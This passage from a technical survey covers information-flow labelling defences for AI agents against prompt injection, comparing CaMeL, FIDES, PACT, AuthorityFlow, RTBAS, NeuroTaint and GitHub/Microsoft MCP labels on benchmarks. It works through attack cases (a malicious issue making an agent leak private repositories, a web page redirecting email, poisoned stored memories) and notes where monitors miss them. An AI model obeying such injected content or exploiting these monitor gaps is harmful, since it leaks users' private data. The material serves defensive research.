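The classification of CaMeL looks wrong. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) explain that CaMeL attaches to each value a record of its origin and permitted recipients. Each tool has its own policy, which can check these records and require, for example, that a particular argument come from a trusted source. Such a policy could allow T2 and refuse T5. However, Girrens and Wang point out that the guarantee depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

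In PACT's tests, the reimplemented CaMeL blocked six of nine harmless calls because untrusted content filled an argument that carried no authority, but a CaMeL policy can permit that. In the AgentDojo runs above, FIDES was never more secure than no defence, whereas Costa and colleagues had earlier found no successful injections once FIDES enforced its policies. The two teams used different models and policies. Fan and colleagues have shown that fine-grained policies do better than coarse ones, but not that PACT would do better than FIDES or CaMeL if those systems also had fine-grained policies.

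Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, is a clearer example of a whole-call check. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and SPA tracks a separate label for every variable in the plan, but each tool has only one input policy. SPA combines the labels of all the arguments, and of any condition that led to the call, into one label and compares it with that policy. If `send_email` requires trusted input, SPA rejects a plan with an untrusted body even if the recipient is trusted.

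In its standard mode on AgentDojo, using gpt-5.4-nano, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks with its label checks off and 29.0% with them on. About 53% of the runs ended because the checks rejected the plan, typically because it passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required higher-integrity input. Four of 949 attacks (0.4%) succeeded with the checks off, and none did with them on. Most of the protection came from planning before reading anything untrusted. Girrens and Wang list separate integrity requirements for each argument as one way a future system could recover some of the lost utility.

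### When the right source depends on the request

A fixed role can also be too strict. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to retrieve a supplier's invoice and, the next day, to pay it. The account number is a target, so PACT's defaults would require it to come from the user, but the user expects the agent to find it. Simply allowing the invoice to supply it would be unsafe, because in this example an attacker has put his own account number there.

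Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this kind of attack parameter poisoning. The agent takes the action the user wanted, but an attacker has chosen one of the argument values. Their defence, AuthorityFlow, uses a language model to work out from the user's request which parts of the available information may determine which facts. For example, a protected payee record might be allowed to determine an account number while the note attached to a transaction is not, even if the same tool returns both. AuthorityFlow fixes these permissions before it examines the proposed arguments. It then traces each argument back to its evidence and checks whether that evidence supports the value and comes from a source permitted to determine it.

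Wang and colleagues tested AuthorityFlow on 144 pairs of harmless and attacked tasks, with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent. It cut attack success from 93.06% to 9.03%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 90.28% to 82.64%. When they removed the part that adapts permissions to the request, attack success hardly changed, at 7.64%, but the agent completed only 59.72% of harmless tasks. This is direct evidence that a fixed level of trust for each source obstructs useful work.

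The flexibility reduces security somewhat, because the permissions now depend on a model's judgement. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, attack success rose to 24.31%. In the same benchmark, CaMeL with its policies switched on let through one attack (0.69%), compared with AuthorityFlow's 13, but completed only 43.75% of the harmless tasks. The low attack rate fits Girrens and Wang's account of CaMeL's argument policies but doesn't prove it, since a monitor that blocked nearly everything would also let few attacks through.

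Another approach is to learn which sources normally fill each argument. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records the provenance of every argument in past legitimate runs and trains a classifier on the patterns. If a new call is ambiguous, the system checks whether its sensitive values are on an allowlist and come from trusted sources. If the call is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request. Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. Nobody has to write a contract, but the agent reports the provenance of its own arguments. An injected instruction could tell it to report that an attacker's address came from the user, and Sequeira and colleagues do not treat these reports as fully trustworthy.

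*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the user's request, but it checks what a call would do as well as where its arguments came from. It turns the request into a grant of authority with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time. Before each call, it works out the call's effects and checks them against that grant. This could catch some of the tool-selection attacks that PACT excludes. If a user asks only to look at open issues, a properly limited grant would not cover publishing a pull request, even if the repository name is trustworthy.

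In tests on eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, while losing at most three points of utility. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security gain to the check on effects. PACE also analyses how untrusted data could influence a call, and it can block the call for that reason alone. The tested configuration can reverse such a block when the effects are authorised, so it lacks the full guarantee that Li and colleagues prove for a stricter version.

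### Letting the arguments change a tool's label

MCP has no argument roles, but *SEP-1862*, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), would let a tool's hints depend on the arguments of a particular call. It addresses the problem that a server's tool list is static. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, the developer gyorgy gives the example of a tool named `manage_files` that can either read or delete files. Its hints have to cover the worst case, so the tool looks destructive even when the agent only wants to read.

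Under the proposal, the client could send the intended arguments to the server through a new method, `tools/resolve`, before making the call. The server would reply with hints for that call alone. It could describe `manage_files` as read-only for a read and destructive for a deletion.

This would bring the label closer to the actual call, but unlike a PACT contract, it depends on an argument's value and ignores its provenance. A mail server could report whether an address is inside the company, but not whether the user or a web page supplied it, because only the agent's side has that information. The server would also supply the new hints itself, so one that gives false information in its tool list could give false hints too. If the user doesn't trust the server, the preliminary question is itself a risk, because the client would send the arguments before deciding whether the call is safe.

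### The five tasks with argument labels

Applying PACT's check to the example agent requires choosing a role for each argument. Suppose `recipient`, `url` and the `repo` argument of the two writing tools are targets, whose values must come from sources trusted at least as much as the user. Every `body` is content and may come from any source. The remaining arguments, including the `repo` of the reading tools, are selectors, which may also come from any source because they only pick what to read or which issue to answer. Assume also that the user names the web page, the email address and the public repository in the request, and that PACT reconstructs all provenance correctly.

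| Task | Target in the last call | Who supplied it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, harmless | public repository | user | allowed |
| T2, harmless | colleague's address | user | allowed |
| T3, harmless | public repository | user | allowed |
| T4, attack | public repository | user | missed attack |
| T5, attack | attacker's address | web page | attack stopped |

The three harmless tasks that tool labels blocked now all pass, and the monitor still stops T5. It misses T4 because the user named the destination, a public repository, and the stolen files travel in the body, which may carry any content. Fan and colleagues place this content-channel attack outside PACT's guarantee. T3 has the same weakness, since the monitor allows a comment that quotes the public search result but would also allow one that quoted a private result.

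The monitor can stop T4 earlier if the `repo` argument of `get_file` also counts as a target. The private repository's name came from the malicious issue, so it is external and the monitor refuses the read. T1 still passes because the user named the repository it needs. But the stricter role would block a harmless task in which an issue correctly points the agent to a related repository. PACT's default rules go further and treat file paths as targets. T1 would then fail whenever the agent learned from the issue which file to fix, and bug reports normally provide that information.

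Even the stricter role stops T4 only if the user has not mentioned the private repository. If the user asks the agent to compare a public issue with private notes, both repository names come from the user. If the agent then follows an instruction in the issue to paste the notes into a pull request, every target in the resulting calls will pass.

Applying the basic rule to each argument's value would not fix this. In T2 the body combines an untrusted page with a private note, so the rule would block a harmless email. In T4 the body contains only private files that trusted colleagues wrote, so the rule would treat it as trusted and let it out. The issue influenced the decision to copy the files but left no trace in the copied text. To refuse the final call, the monitor must compare a confidentiality label on the body with the audience of the public repository. That label depends on which repository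 `get_file` opened.

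## How can one tool reach both public and private resources?

`get_file` opens a public repository in T1 and a private one in T4, and a resource label makes use of this difference. The `repo` argument names the resource, and the service that holds the resource already keeps a record of who may open it. The server looks up that record when the agent makes the call and labels the result accordingly:

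```
get_file(public repository, path)     → (untrusted, public)
get_file(private repository, path)    → (trusted, private)
```

A single label on the whole tool has to be (untrusted, private) for every call, because the tool can reach both untrusted public repositories and private ones. Looking up each repository's label avoids this, and nobody has to mark the repositories by hand. The same method works for a document with a list of permitted readers or a chat channel with a list of members.

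Microsoft sends security labels in MCP's general metadata field, so clients that don't support labels still work. For servers that provide no labels, it suggests inferring them from a tool's annotations: results from open-world tools are untrusted, and results from tools that require a login are private. If an agent reads GitHub through a logged-in account, this method would label even a public file as both untrusted and private. This is safe, but it blocks some harmless actions, as labeling whole tools does.

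### What GitHub's server returns

Operators can turn on experimental labels in the GitHub MCP server. According to Microsoft, these mark files and issues from public repositories as "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories as "private" and "trusted". Copilot CLI adds them to its session label, but so far it checks only selected tools from the GitHub server. If an agent read a private file through GitHub and then emailed it through a separate mail server, Copilot CLI would not check the email.

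GitHub's own documentation of the labels, on pkg.go.dev, is more detailed than Microsoft's summary and differs from it on one important point:

| Content | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Files and commits | untrusted in public repositories, trusted in private ones | same as the repository |
| Issues | always untrusted | same as the repository |
| Logs of automated jobs | always untrusted | same as the repository |
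| Releases | trusted | private if the repository is private or any release is a draft |
| List of collaborators | trusted | always private |
| Security alerts | untrusted | always private |

The last three rows show why a repository's visibility isn't enough to determine the label. A public repository can have draft releases that outsiders can't see, and its security alerts may contain a leaked password that GitHub's scanner has found. If the label copied the repository's visibility, an agent could post that password in a public comment without triggering the basic rule. GitHub's labels therefore depend on the kind of content as well as where it is stored.

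A visibility lookup can also fail. In a test that GitHub wrote for its issue-reading tool, the request for the repository's visibility returns a server error, and the tool then returns its result without a label. The client needs a rule for missing labels. If it applies the most restrictive label, a brief outage will block harmless work, but if it leaves the session label unchanged, private text can enter the session as though it were public.

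### Does private mean trusted?

The two descriptions differ on the text of issues in private repositories. Microsoft reports it as trusted, whereas GitHub's documentation treats issue text as attacker-controllable in every repository.

GitHub's choice is safer. Suppose a company forwards customers' support emails into the issue tracker of a private repository, much as the companies exposed to the Jira attack did. An outsider sends an email asking the agent to copy the customer list into a public pull request. The monitor blocks the pull request if private issues count as untrusted. If they count as trusted, the session label is (trusted, private) after the agent reads the email and the list, and the basic rule lets the pull request through.

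Files are harder to label because the person who adds a file may not have written its contents. Both descriptions treat files in private repositories as trusted, and GitHub's reason is that only collaborators can add them. But the private note in T2 might contain a paragraph pasted from a web page, and many private repositories include copies of other people's software. Access permissions identify who added a file, which is weaker evidence that it can be trusted than knowing who wrote it. Both versions of the labels would treat an instruction hidden in the pasted paragraph as trusted.

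GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate product that runs agents when something happens in a repository, uses a more detailed scale. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of integrity, from highest to lowest: "merged", "approved", "unapproved", "none" and "blocked". The level of a piece of content depends on its author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The workflow's owner sets a minimum level, and a gateway removes content below that level before the model sees it.

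Every item in a private repository counts as "approved", the same level as text from the project's owners. The forwarded support email would therefore pass a filter set to "approved". GitHub also doesn't filter private repositories unless the owner turns a filter on.

The two products also label public code differently. The MCP server labels committed files in a public repository as untrusted because any outsider can contribute through a pull request. Agentic Workflows gives the same files its highest trust level once a maintainer has merged them. A merge is reasonable evidence that a file is safe if maintainers read what they merge, but a maintainer reviewing code may not be looking for instructions aimed at an agent.

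For public repositories, the default minimum is "approved". This would stop T4 at its first step if a stranger wrote the malicious issue, because the agent would never see it. It would also stop T1 if a stranger wrote the honest bug report, unless a maintainer endorsed the report first, for example by adding an approval tag. The GitHub MCP server's lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) introduced for public repositories, would also hide a stranger's honest bug report, because it shows the agent only content from collaborators who can push code.

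Filtering incoming text does not protect confidentiality. GitHub Next acknowledged that integrity filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories, because the system recorded which private repositories data came from but did not yet act on that record. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security found that an attacker could extract private data from Agentic Workflows by posting a single crafted issue in a public repository, without logging in to the victim's systems.

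By July, the gateway had stronger defaults. According to GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, a workflow in a public repository can read only public repositories unless its owner changes the setting. This limits the session instead of only labelling it. The gateway also checks the visibility of the places a workflow writes to.

### Labels on destinations

A destination is also a resource, and its label can come from the same kind of lookup. `add_comment` is a public sink when it posts to a public repository, where anyone can read the comment, and a fairly private channel when it posts to a private one, where only people with access can.

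Agentic Workflows tags data from a private repository with a label such as `private:owner/repo`, and each output server has a list of tags that it accepts. If a workflow may read only that repository, GitHub derives an accept list containing only that tag. If it may read all repositories, the derived list accepts everything, so this check blocks nothing and protection depends on the separate visibility check.

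Microsoft's example for Teams, its workplace chat product, uses reader sets. Before an agent posts to a channel, the policy asks the Teams server for the channel's current members and subtracts the people who may read the message:

```
missing = channel members − permitted readers of the message

if the context is trusted:     allow
else if missing is empty:      allow
else:                          ask the user, and list the missing people
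```

In the sample call, the agent tries to tell a channel that the company will announce a new model on Friday. The agent has read something untrusted, and the message has two permitted readers. If those two are the only members of the channel, the message goes out. If there is a third member, the user sees a warning that sending the message would reveal it to that person. The user can judge this without knowing how the agent works, which makes it much more useful than asking whether to allow a tool call. The policy refuses only when it can't compute the list of members who aren't permitted readers, for instance because the membership lookup failed.

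Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define the two conditions behind this policy. Each sets the highest label that a call may have:

```
trusted action:    context and the arguments that matter  ⊑  (trusted, ⊤)
permitted flow:    data being sent                        ⊑  (⊤, R)
```

Here ⊤ is the most restrictive value, which means that half of the label can take any value. R is the set of recipients. A label with fewer readers ranks higher, so the second condition holds only if everyone in R may read the data.

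Tools that take consequential actions must satisfy the trusted action policy. Tools that send data out must satisfy either that policy or the one requiring that every recipient be allowed to read the data. Their calls therefore fail only if the context is untrusted and some recipient isn't allowed to read the data. The basic rule sets the same condition if "private" means that some recipient is missing from the reader set.

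When an agent keeps one session label, the set of people allowed to read its output shrinks quickly. After it reads the two emails from Priya and Marco, only Alex may read what it writes. The permitted flow policy correctly stops the agent from sending Marco the sales figures, but it also stops the agent from thanking Priya for her own email without asking Alex. An agent working through an inbox will reach this state as soon as it has read messages from two people who were not on the same thread.

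The example also depends on the emails being untrusted. If the mail system counted messages from colleagues as trusted, the Teams policy would allow the reply to Marco at its first step and never compare the readers. The exception for trusted contexts relies on the agent doing what the user wants when there is no attacker, so it doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. A wrong integrity label can also make the policy skip the confidentiality check, which makes it riskier to assume that private content is trusted.

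### Resources with no access list

A web page or software package has no member list from which to infer trust, so someone has to rate it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each resource a provenance label, such as "verified repository", "popular package", "unknown web content" or "generated code". Each label has a trust tier and may carry restrictions, such as requiring the agent to inspect a package before running it, or to run it without access to the network or to secrets.

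This is more flexible than a choice between trusted and untrusted. An agent that writes software has to install packages written by strangers, and a rule that blocks every consequential action after the agent reads untrusted content would prevent most of its work. Popularity is a rough guide to whether a package is trustworthy, since an attacker who takes over a popular package inherits its reputation. Restricting what the package can do limits the damage in that case.

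In AIRGuard, permission for an action has to come from the user's task, a protected policy or the user's explicit consent, and even a highly trusted resource can't grant it. AIRGuard records who granted the permission, which targets it covers and when it expires. It then checks each proposed action against this permission, considering the trust labels of the target and the resource that prompted the action. In T4, the malicious issue can prompt the agent to publish private files, but the user asked the agent only to look at open issues, so nothing authorises the pull request.

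Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, a benchmark with 91 attacks hidden in skills and helper files. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 91 | 3 of 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 91 | 5 of 91 |

On a second benchmark, DTAP-150, the agent with Haiku 4.5 completed 76% of harmless tasks under AIRGuard, compared with 52% under ARGUS and 42% under MELON, two other runtime defences. AIRGuard also simulates the effects of sensitive actions and looks for dangerous sequences of calls, so these figures don't show how much its trust tiers contribute.

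### The five tasks with resource labels

For the example agent, suppose the monitor keeps one session label, uses GitHub's labels for repositories, and looks up the readers of both the data and the destination. It applies the basic rule:

| Task | Session label before the last call | Who receives the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, harmless | untrusted, readable by everyone | everyone | allowed |
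| T2, harmless | untrusted, readable by people with access to the note | the colleague | allowed |
| T3, harmless | untrusted, readable by people with access to every private repository in the results | everyone | false block |
| T4, attack | untrusted, readable by people with access to the private repository | everyone | attack stopped |
| T5, attack | untrusted, readable by people with access to the note | the attacker | attack stopped |

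The monitor now separates T1 from T4 because only T4 opens a private repository. It also stops the variant of T4 in which the user names both repositories, because the notes are still private and the pull request is still public. Even the stricter argument labels missed that variant.

T1 passes only under the basic rule. If the agent's owner classifies opening a pull request as a consequential action, the trusted action policy applies, and the monitor blocks the bug fix because the agent has read a stranger's issue.

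T2 passes only because the monitor uses reader sets. With a plain yes-or-no label, the session would be untrusted and private, and the monitor would block both the email to the colleague and the one to the attacker. GitHub's server returns only the word "private", and the client is supposed to look up the actual readers on GitHub when data is about to leave. That works easily for a comment on GitHub, but for an email the client also has to match email addresses to GitHub accounts. The Teams policy avoids this problem because the channel's members and the message's readers are both lists of Teams user IDs.

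The monitor blocks T5 because the attacker isn't permitted to read the note. If the web page had redirected the email to another colleague with access to the same repository, the monitor would have allowed it. The summary would have gone to the wrong person, but it would have revealed only secrets that person could already read. Checking where the recipient's address came from would catch this mistake.

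T3 remains blocked because `search_code` opens many repositories in one call. GitHub's documentation describes the same rule for its issue search, where one match in a private repository makes the whole result private. The rule exists because the result arrives as a single block of text. Once the model has read the result, it can copy any part of it anywhere, and the monitor makes a single decision about what leaves. Labelling the public match separately would be unsafe unless the system could also keep the matches apart.

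An earlier GitHub proposal would have labeled a search "public" if any matching repository was public. The monitor would then have allowed T3, but it would also have allowed a public comment quoting one of the private matches. The released documentation has the safe rule, which labels a search "private" if any matching repository is private.

### Publishing private data on purpose

Sometimes a user does want to publish something private, and asks the agent to answer a public issue with a paragraph from a private file. The agent calls `list_issues` on the public repository, `get_file` on the private one and `add_comment` on the public one. The first two calls and the session label before the comment are the same as in T4, so the monitor blocks the comment.

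A finer-grained label would not help, because the paragraph is private whether the label covers the tool, the repository or the paragraph alone. Argument roles would allow the comment, but only because they do not track confidentiality, which is also why they allow T4. The request is legitimate because the user has decided to release the paragraph, so the system needs some form of declassification at every level of labelling.

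The exception for trusted contexts declassifies data automatically. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, the monitor treats the user's request as permission. Kolluri and colleagues call this robust declassification because an injected instruction can't trigger it. The exception doesn't cover the request above because the agent has read a public issue, which is untrusted. The monitor therefore has to prompt the user for approval.

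Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an agent that plans around the security policies and can ask the user to endorse untrusted data, meaning to mark it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The researchers deliberately provided no equivalent for private data. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each one separately.

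On the AgentDojo benchmark, PRUDENTIA cut the approvals needed for completed tasks by a factor of up to 1.9, and it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were allowed. The tests used harmless tasks and assumed that a person would approve every request. They measure how often an agent would interrupt its user, but not whether users would refuse dangerous requests.

GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July, added a broader permission to Agentic Workflows through a setting called `private-to-public-flows`. Setting it to `allow` removes both the restriction to public repositories and the check on the visibility of destinations. The owner can instead list servers to exempt from the visibility check. Strict mode rejects `allow` but accepts the list. Either option suits a workflow whose purpose is to publish private material, such as release notes drafted in a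 private repository. But the permission stays in force for later runs, and it also applies to calls that an attacker caused.

Under the basic rule, the assumption that private files are trusted matters only for declassification. If the monitor treated these files as untrusted, none of the five results would change, and the agent could still send private data to people allowed to read it. It would have to ask only before releasing private data to anyone else, which is when a pasted instruction could do the most harm. The assumption matters more under the trusted action policy. Without it, an agent that had read a private file would need approval for every consequential action, including changes to the same private repository.

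## What do labels on single data items add?

Repository labels still block T3 because a single search returns both public and private matches. Labelling each match separately might help, and FIDES allows this because it can label any part of a structured result.

Microsoft has a version of this for MCP. The server sends the labels alongside the result and uses JSONPath, a standard notation for addresses within structured data, to show what each label covers. `$` is the whole result, and `$.hits[1]` is the second entry in its list of hits, because counting starts at zero. A search by the example agent might return one public and one private hit:

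```
{ "hits": [
    { "repo": "website", "text": "Retry after 30 seconds." },
    { "repo": "payroll", "text": "Retry the salary export." } ] }

$.hits[0]    untrusted, readable by everyone
$.hits[1]    trusted, readable by {user, colleagues}
```

The server doesn't have to label every node, because a label passes down to everything inside its node and up to any enclosing node that has no label of its own. Both fields of the first hit are therefore untrusted and public. The list and the whole result take their labels from the two hits. Under Microsoft's general rule for combining data, they are untrusted and readable only by the user and colleagues.

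If the server explicitly labels an enclosing node, the node keeps that label even when data inside it has a stricter one. In Microsoft's sample message to a Teams channel, the message text has two permitted readers, but the whole call is labeled "public". The Teams policy works because it looks up the label on the text. A simpler client that checked only the outermost label would treat the message as public.

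Existing products make little use of labels on single data items. GitHub's server labels only whole results, and Microsoft describes finer labels as future work, although it has released a gateway for experimenting with them. SEP-1913, the draft that would add annotations to tool responses, is not part of the MCP standard.

### What happens when a model reads both hits

Suppose the model reads both hits and writes a comment that quotes the public one. The comment gets the combined label of everything the model read:

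```
(untrusted, everyone) ⊔ (trusted, {user, colleagues})
    = (untrusted, {user, colleagues})
```

The monitor then blocks the comment, just as it did when one label covered the whole search result. The server labelled each hit separately, but the labels merged when the model read the hits.

The monitor has to assume that the private hit influenced the comment, because a language model leaves no record of which inputs it used. Even if the comment quotes the public hit exactly, the private hit may have affected which sentence the model quoted.

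This assumption causes label creep. If a search returns 49 public files and one private note, everything the model writes afterwards is labeled as private as the note, however little the note matters to the current step. Starting a new session clears the label, but the agent also loses what it has learned.

Labels on single data items are therefore useful only if the system keeps some items away from the model or can show that an item didn't affect the output.

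### How FIDES keeps items apart

When a tool result arrives, FIDES compares the label of its outermost node with the label of the conversation so far. If showing the node to the model would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores the node in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise, it checks each part inside the node the same way. The model can still see the rest of the result, and the conversation's label doesn't change.

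The model can then pass a variable on without reading it. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the emails can't influence the choice of tool or recipient, because the model that makes those choices never sees them.

A summary is harder because some model has to read the text. For this, FIDES uses a quarantined model, which can read variables but can't call tools. In T2, the calls could look like this:

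```
fetch_page(url)                            → #page     untrusted, public
get_file(private repository, path)         → #note     trusted, private
query_llm("Summarise", #page, #note)       → #summary  untrusted, private
send_email(colleague, #summary)
```

The summary has the combined label of the page and the note, because the rule for combining labels still applies to the quarantined model's output. The conversation remains trusted and public because that output is confined to one variable. A malicious page can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary.

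In some tasks, the main model needs information from the hidden data to choose its next step. It can reveal a variable, but this raises the label of the conversation. To limit the damage, it can query the quarantined model for an answer of a restricted type, such as yes/no or a choice from a fixed list. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user wants to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The reviews stay in a variable, and the main model receives only the answer "true". A dishonest review could cause an unwanted booking, but it couldn't give the main model new instructions.

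FIDES adds each data item's type to its label. Types that can carry more information rank higher, so a yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action after an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not after untrusted free text. This works less well for secrets, because a combined label doesn't record how many answers it covers. Twenty yes-or-no answers together still have the type "yes or no", although they can distinguish about a million possibilities. A policy that releases private yes-or-no answers would also need to limit how many it releases.

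### FIDES's results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. For comparison, they used a basic planner that starts with the same labels but merges them into one label for the conversation. The difference between the two planners therefore shows what an agent gains by keeping items apart. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks that each completed while enforcing its policies:

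| AgentDojo suite | GPT-4o, merged labels | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, merged labels | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four suites, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1. It did worse on the travel suite. The policies let many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, so merged labels did little harm there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. The gap nearly disappeared with o1, the stronger model, and newer models may handle variables better still.

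With o1, much of FIDES's task completion depends on the quarantined model. A planner that could pass variables along but never read their contents completed about 20% of tasks on average, compared with 61% for FIDES. The basic planner, with no policy checks, completed 84%.

Part of the remaining loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy is supposed to stop a payment that an untrusted file requested. Hiding data is least useful when the agent needs the data to decide what to do. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of calls depended on the contents of tool results in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks.

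With GPT-4o and no policy checks, AgentDojo's strongest attack succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. With checks on, it never succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had misclassified, such as counting a blocked call as a successful attack. They also exclude injections that only changed the wording of an answer, which FIDES doesn't try to prevent. Since merged labels also stopped the attacks, the benefit of finer handling was that the agent completed more harmless work.

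These tests provide little evidence about T3. Costa and colleagues hid data from the model only if it was untrusted, and relied on the final policy check to protect private data. Under GitHub's labels, files in private repositories count as trusted, so the tested version would have shown the model the private search hit. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but an owner labelling a real inbox doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

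One banking task shows both the benefit and the risk of labelling single fields. The user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The transaction amounts and dates were trusted, but the descriptions were not, so FIDES hid the descriptions from the model. The model saw one unusually large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The conversation remained trusted and the policy allowed the change, but the model had acted on incomplete information.

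### Estimating what influenced the output

A less restrictive approach lets the agent collect everything in one conversation and estimates, before each step, which parts it needs. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the conversation into labelled regions. A screener picks out the regions that seem relevant to the next step, and the system combines their labels. It then removes every region whose label is more restrictive than the combined label and lets the model continue with the rest.

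In T3, a good screener would pick only the public hit. The combined label would be untrusted and public, so RTBAS would remove the private hit and allow the comment. If the screener picked both hits, the label would be untrusted and private, and RTBAS would ask the user before posting. If it picked neither, the model would lack the text it needs. Neither mistake would put the private text into the comment without the user's approval, because the model can't copy text that RTBAS has removed. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a bad estimate makes the agent less useful but doesn't break the security policy. One gap remains because the screener reads everything, so private text can affect which regions it picks.

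RTBAS has two screeners. One asks a second language model which regions matter. The other uses a small open model to measure attention, which is roughly how strongly each region affects the words the agent produces. It then feeds the measurements to a classifier trained on 40 AgentDojo cases. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data.

With GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy. In one further case, the injected text was in a document that counted as written by the user, so RTBAS treated it as trusted. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. The agent did much worse on Slack, completing only 22% and 33% of tasks respectively. Many of those tasks involve reading an untrusted website and then acting on it, so knowing exactly which input mattered doesn't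 help.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tests of accidental privacy leaks in shopping, payments and flight booking. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

| Method | Unnecessary requests for confirmation | Needed requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
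| Remove all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |

A missed request here means the system silently removed private data that the task needed, such as a card number for a booking. The language-model screener identified exactly the right categories of private data for 70% of calls. The attention screener did so for 57.3%, barely better than the 56.7% from assuming that every call uses every secret. Using either screener roughly doubled the time and tokens that the banking tasks took.

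Estimating influence after the model has read everything is much riskier, because nothing has been removed and a wrong estimate can give private text a public label. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, avoid this risk by using their estimates only to audit finished runs. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool call. It first checks whether the call's arguments contain text from the source, either copied or reworded. If not, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral.

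The last check matters for attacks like T4, where the malicious text affects what the agent does but doesn't appear in what the agent sends. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's research to an outside address. The agent sends the research but none of the poisoned text, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, untrusted content is meant to influence a sensitive call. With gpt-4.1-mini as the agent, NeuroTaint detected the influence in 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. A baseline modelled on FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for the baseline.

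This isn't a fair test of FIDES as a defence. The baseline treats any path from a source to a sink as evidence of influence, so it raises alarms even when the two merely occur in the same run. FIDES makes a similar assumption on purpose, because it has to stop leaks and can't determine whether the data had an influence. The baseline's misses are more surprising, because a system that labels everything the model has read should raise too many alarms rather than too few, at least within one session. The baseline raised none on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

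NeuroTaint's accuracy is good for auditing but would be poor for removing labels. It missed 13 of 200 cases, ten of them because the agent had reworded the source or recalled it indirectly. If a monitor used these estimates to classify text as free of private data, an attacker could try to produce that kind of rewording.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three directions for research on this problem. One would replace yes-or-no labels with a measure of how much information an output contains about each input. Another would remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change. NeuroTaint's last check approximates this by having a model predict the change. The third would trace influence through the internal workings of the agent's model.

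### Labels on stored memories

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and a session label can't protect those notes if it disappears when the session ends. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious comment on a pull request. One agent reads the comment and saves a summary that repeats its instructions. Another agent later retrieves the summary, treats it as trusted and deploys malicious code.

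AgentKernel, a proposed operating system for agents, would label each stored memory with its origin and how far the agent can trust it. An agent could retrieve only memories whose labels suit its identity and clearance. In the example, the summary would still count as untrusted when the second agent found it, however many sessions had passed. NeuroTaint similarly saves labels with the stored text and restores them on retrieval for its audits.

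Labelling each memory is more precise than giving everything from a session the same label, but only if the agent wrote the memories from separate material. If a model reads ten documents and then saves ten notes, each note may draw on all ten documents, so it needs their combined label. Labels also merge when an agent retrieves several memories into one conversation. Zou and colleagues present an architecture and a security analysis, but they don't measure how often per-memory labels would allow work that session labels block.

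### Where one item ends and another begins

Labelling each item requires deciding what counts as an item, which is an open problem for the text a model reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages, or labelling web text by the site it came from.

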